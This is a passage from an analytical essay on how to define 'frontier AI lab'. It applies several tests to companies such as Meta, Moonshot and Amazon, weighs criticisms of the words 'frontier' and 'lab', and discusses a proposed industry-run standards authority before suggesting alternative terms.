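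One way to judge the dispute is to ask whether a company would keep improving if the American companies stopped releasing models. A company that only copied would stall near the level of the last model it copied, while one with good researchers and training methods of its own would slow down but keep improving. Moonshot's heavy use of reinforcement learning, which doesn't need answers from another model, suggests that it would keep improving, though probably more slowly.

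Distillation matters if "frontier lab" means a company that could take the lead, but not if it means a company with a model near the best, because abilities copied from another model still count.

### Open weights

None of the official tests depends on whether a company publishes its models' weights, and it would be odd if they did. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only through Moonshot's own services for about eleven days, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page listed it as proprietary. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November, but doing so did not bring the company any closer to the frontier.

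Meta would be especially hard to classify by openness. It has published the weights of a small distilled model but withheld those of its flagship, and when it released Muse Wonder, it had not said whether it would publish that model's weights. The decision could affect how much documentation Meta must provide under the EU's AI Act, but not how capable the model is.

Open weights still suggest that a company isn't leading. On 1 September, the top four models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla. A company with the best model can charge a lot for access to it, while one that is behind, or short of chips, has more to gain from letting others run its model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight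 AI models* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines.

Chip shortages can't fully explain why open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Amazon has plenty of computing power, but when it published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Raschka found the model 175 days behind the closed frontier, though the best American open-weight model. Amazon has signed the Seoul pledge, published a safety framework and joined the Frontier Model Forum, but it isn't on the Future of Life Institute's list. The institute chose its companies months before Ergo came out, so it might add Amazon now.

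### New companies without a leading model

Investors and journalists also use "frontier lab" for start-ups with famous founders and a lot of money. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within months and planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. Reflection AI raised a similar amount that year to build open-weight frontier models in the United States.

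The Future of Life Institute's rule cannot include companies like these until they release a model, because it requires a company to have a leading model now or to have had one in the past. State law would include them sooner, as soon as they started a large enough training run. Some have since begun to release models. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, discussed a small model from Thinking Machines alongside Ergo, and Artificial Analysis now includes Reflection among the developers it tracks.

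"Aspiring frontier lab" would be a more accurate label for a well-funded start-up that plans to overtake the leaders but doesn't yet have a leading product. Most of these start-ups won't succeed, and calling all of them frontier labs gives them credit for their fundraising. There is still a reasonable case for using the label early, because OpenAI and Anthropic were once such start-ups, and someone who ignored them then would have missed the companies that mattered most.

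### Five companies under four tests

The table applies four tests to five of the disputed companies. One is the Forum's test of whether a company's model beats every model that has been in wide use for a year, as that test would apply in December 2026.

| Company | On the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list | Signed the Seoul pledge | Has a model that beats all those in wide use for a year | Has trained a model above 10^26 |
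|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging by September's Intelligence Index | Unknown |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Moonshot | No | No | Yes, on Raschka's measure | Probably not |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes, on Raschka's measure | Unknown (Ergo probably not) |

Moonshot has the best open-weight model in the world, but it passes only the test that directly measures what a model can do. It is unknown whether any of the five would pass the White House's test, because its benchmarks are classified.

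### Unreleased models

Outside rankings cover only models that outsiders can use, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations. In June it released a successor with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Raschka puts Ergo's lag at about six months, measured from Fable 5. If Mythos Preview would have scored equally well, Ergo's true lag behind Anthropic was nearly eight months.

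The difference may now be larger. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Chinese companies and Meta may have unreleased models too, so the gap between public models could overstate or understate the real gap, but the Axios report suggests that it understates it.

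If the leaders did stop releasing their best models, they would gradually fall on public leaderboards, even if their actual lead was growing. Moonshot or Meta could then take first place without having caught up. The Future of Life Institute's rule would handle this better than a leaderboard because it keeps past leaders that are still investing, but the institute would have to find out whether they were.

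## Objections to the words "frontier" and "lab", and the replies

People who agree about which companies belong to the group still argue about what to call it. Some object to "lab" because it makes businesses sound like research institutes, and some object to "frontier" because of the word's history. Others think the full label helps a few companies write the rules that apply to them.

### "Lab"

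*Stop calling them labs*, a post by a user called Sawyer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word "lab" misleads people because it suggests a harmless group extending human knowledge. Sawyer points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell software to huge numbers of people, employ lobbyists and compete for tens of billions of dollars of investment. Sawyer concludes that people concerned about AI risk would think more clearly if they called these organizations AI companies.

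The description of the companies is hard to dispute, and later events have made it harder. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). When the company filed its prospectus in October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* (2026) that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric.

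Sawyer also points out that nobody called Facebook, Amazon, Apple or Netflix a lab, although all of them employ many researchers. One commenter replied that OpenAI and DeepMind were different, because in their early years "lab" suited them about as well as it suited Bell Labs. Sawyer agreed, so they disagreed only about whether the old name had been an accident.

Several commenters defended "lab" as useful. "AI company" could mean Palantir, which markets itself as one, or a start-up that puts a thin layer of software over ChatGPT, whereas "AI lab" means a company that trains large models itself. Sawyer answered that "AI bananas" would mark the difference just as well. Another commenter objected that people already say "AI lab" and that scientific experiments are a major part of these companies' work.

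That is true, but drug companies run experiments too, and, as Sawyer pointed out, people call them "Big Pharma", not "frontier medicine labs". There is good reason to have a special term that separates companies that train large models from those that only use them, but that isn't much of a reason to choose "lab", since "frontier AI company" separates them equally well.

It is less clear how listeners react to the word "lab". One commenter thought it brings to mind mad scientists and things that escape, which might make the public more wary. Sawyer replied that biosafety and nuclear weapons labs have a dangerous reputation but "computer labs" don't, and that "lab" on its own sounds harmless. Another commenter said the question was testable and guessed that people would rate "labs" as safer and more responsible, but warned that intuitions about such effects are unreliable.

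A simple test would be to show two random groups the same news story, with "lab" in one version and "company" in the other, and ask how strictly the government should regulate the organisation. Nobody in the thread cited such an experiment, so both sides were relying on intuition.

The answer may also depend on the audience. A participant in the thread admitted that the word "lab" alone now brought OpenAI to mind, which suggests that the word has lost much of its ordinary meaning among people who work on AI risk. But outsiders also read what these people write, and if they see OpenAI called an "AI lab", they could conclude that it is something other than an AI company.

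Some organisations have changed their usage. A commenter reported that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, had dropped "lab" about a year before the post. On LessWrong, the entry by Arnold and Greenblatt was renamed from "AI Frontier Labs" to "Frontier AI Companies". The note proposing the change called the old name "bad" and the new one probably "more standard", so the stated reason was convention rather than concern about misleading people. The revised entry still refers to people "outside the labs".

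### The frontier metaphor

The case against "frontier" comes from American history. In *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2024) argue that the idea of territory up for grabs gave Americans "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". Theodore Roosevelt, for example, used the idea of the frontier and his belief in white supremacy to justify expansion westward and then, through the Spanish-American War, across the Pacific.

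Sanders and Schneier fear that describing AI as a frontier encourages the same attitude. The essay's introduction in the magazine *Jacobin* more bluntly accuses the technology companies of using the image to "declare themselves accountable to no one and no law". Sanders and Schneier think very large profits could warp people's values in the AI boom much as they did in the California gold rush, though they don't say the two are the same.

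The obvious reply is that "frontier" just means the leading edge, a sense it had long before AI companies adopted the word. The Chinese science minister who used it in 2018 was presumably not thinking about the American West. The historical criticism also fits "AI is the next frontier", which describes AI as a territory for people to occupy, much better than it fits "frontier AI", which ranks some models above others.

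Even if "frontier" has an innocent meaning, it can still carry associations. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* mentions one person who connected the word with American expansion and colonialism. It also cites examples such as John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act as evidence that the word is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. The guide's author assumes that associations with discovery and innovation partly explain the Frontier Model Forum's choice of name. These positive associations probably come partly from the same national story as the negative ones.

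The leading-edge reply therefore clears speakers of meaning anything about conquest, but it doesn't show that the metaphor has no effect on listeners.

The objection is weakest where it suggests that the word "frontier" helps companies escape the law. Anderljung and colleagues brought "frontier AI" into policy to argue for regulation, and California, New York and Illinois have since used "frontier" to decide which companies their rules cover. Sanders and Schneier wrote before any of those laws passed. They could still answer that the laws are light, and the metaphor may well affect how founders see themselves.

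### Does the label bring prestige and power?

Critics also say that the label gives companies prestige, which in turn gives them influence over the rules. This argument depends on three independent claims: that the label raises a company's standing, that companies give it to themselves, and that officials then defer to them.

Companies evidently think the label is worth having. Meta has claimed three times this year to have reached the frontier. Even some opponents of the leading companies accept that the important work happens there. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains of a "permissioned frontier" that the best scientists can reach only by joining "a handful of secretive labs". Most of this standing probably comes from the companies' models and money, though, and would remain if the name changed. The label itself should matter most for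 start-ups without a product, because investors have less other evidence to judge them by.

The objection that companies give themselves the label was largely fair in 2023, when their staff helped write the papers that defined it and four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. It is less fair now that legislatures, the European Commission and outside testers apply criteria the companies don't control. Companies can still call themselves frontier labs in press releases, but readers can check the claim against independent scores.

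The evidence on deference is mixed. At a recent G7 summit, AI companies gave world leaders their own proposal for governing AI, in which governments would share some oversight with the companies through common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* described the companies as acting from a position "analogous to a sovereign power".

But the leaders' lunch also included Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, according to French Tech Journal's *AI pioneer Aidan Gomez warns democracies are losing the AI race*. Cohere signed the Seoul pledge, but few people would rank its models near the top, so a company evidently didn't need a leading model to be included.

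The American government has also been willing to overrule the leading companies rather than defer to them. In June 2026, besides restricting Anthropic's models, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter article from that month, called the result a compulsory licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration.

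### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is a more direct test. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release and probably get most of its funding from industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

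Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

According to Li Jia (李佳), who summarised the report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The organisers hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself, which CAISI already does for the government. Their list of possible leaders included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, but they hadn't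 yet approached everyone on it.

They also hadn't settled who could join. Microsoft, which founded the Frontier Model Forum with the same three companies, wasn't among the reported organisers. Li wrote that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks for that, so if the three companies controlled it, they would in effect decide which competitors counted as frontier companies.

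Gomez called the arrangement a "cartel" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. His main comparison is with credit rating agencies. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, officially designated three agencies but never published criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. They later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

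The comparison works well for funding, because AI companies would mostly fund the body that judged them. It works less well for exclusion. The rating agencies had a government designation that mattered to their customers, whereas no government has yet said that an AI company needs the new authority's approval. At first, the companies left out would simply avoid its tests.

Being left out would start to harm a developer if governments or big customers began to require approval. Li reported that some people in the industry feared such a barrier, especially for open-source developers who had no part in writing the standards. Gomez has a commercial interest, since Cohere sells AI to banks and defence ministries, but other critics don't compete with the three companies in the same way. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Bill Gates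 said self-regulation was not enough for AI.

FINRA may also be a misleading model. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The planned authority would have no such supervisor, and the companies hadn't said how it would enforce its standards. It would therefore threaten competitors less than a real regulator would, but it would also protect everyone else less.

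The three companies originally sought a standards body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. According to Li, the order stalled after public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the body. Three of the least disputed frontier labs therefore lost to Meta, whose membership is disputed, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. This would be surprising if the label gave its holders much power over policy.

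The White House did then tell the three companies to agree on standards before the government got further involved. That lets them write the first draft of any later rules, which could be worth a lot. The administration seems to have done this because it couldn't agree on what to do, more than out of respect for "frontier labs", but the companies benefit either way.

### Wanting the name but not the duties

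The prestige argument is more complicated now that the label has legal consequences. A company that meets the state definitions has duties to publish and report, and the federal government could restrict its best model. It might reasonably want customers and recruits, but not regulators, to think of it as a frontier company.

Meta's behaviour partly fits this pattern, since it advertises its models as frontier models while Zuckerberg opposed a body that would set standards for them. A more innocent explanation is that he didn't want three competitors writing rules for Meta.

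A company can also call itself "frontier" in its advertising and deny that it has the legal status without contradicting itself, because the advertising usually refers to what a model can do, while the status under state law depends on training compute.

### What to say instead

"AI company" is the plainest substitute, and people outside the field understand it immediately, but it is far too broad. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) points out that automated systems called AI produce outputs as different as a suggested price, a hiring recommendation and a deepfake video. Companies also have an incentive to use the name while AI is fashionable. One participant in the forum thread expected most companies to be AI companies within a few years, when the term would distinguish almost none of them.

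"Frontier AI company" solves that problem and removes the suggestion of disinterested research. But it keeps the frontier metaphor and most of the prestige, and it is just as vague as "frontier lab" about which companies qualify. "Company making frontier AI", another suggestion from the thread, at least praises a product that may soon be out of date instead of the company itself, but it is too clumsy to use often.

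"Developer" is more neutral because it describes an activity without implying either research or profit, and it can include a university or a government. But "frontier developer" has an exact meaning in state law, so a journalist who calls Moonshot a frontier developer because Kimi K3.1 Pro is very capable may be wrong about its legal status. The word is safest when tied to a particular model, as in "the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro".

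Replacing "frontier" with "advanced" would avoid the metaphor. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* prefers "advanced AI" as a default because it is neutral and free of jargon, but warns that writers would have to explain how advanced they mean. They should do the same with "frontier", but many don't because the word already sounds technical.

"Frontier AI company" is probably the best general replacement for "frontier lab". When a claim is really about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, naming them is clearer. "Lab" is still the right word for a research group inside one of these companies.
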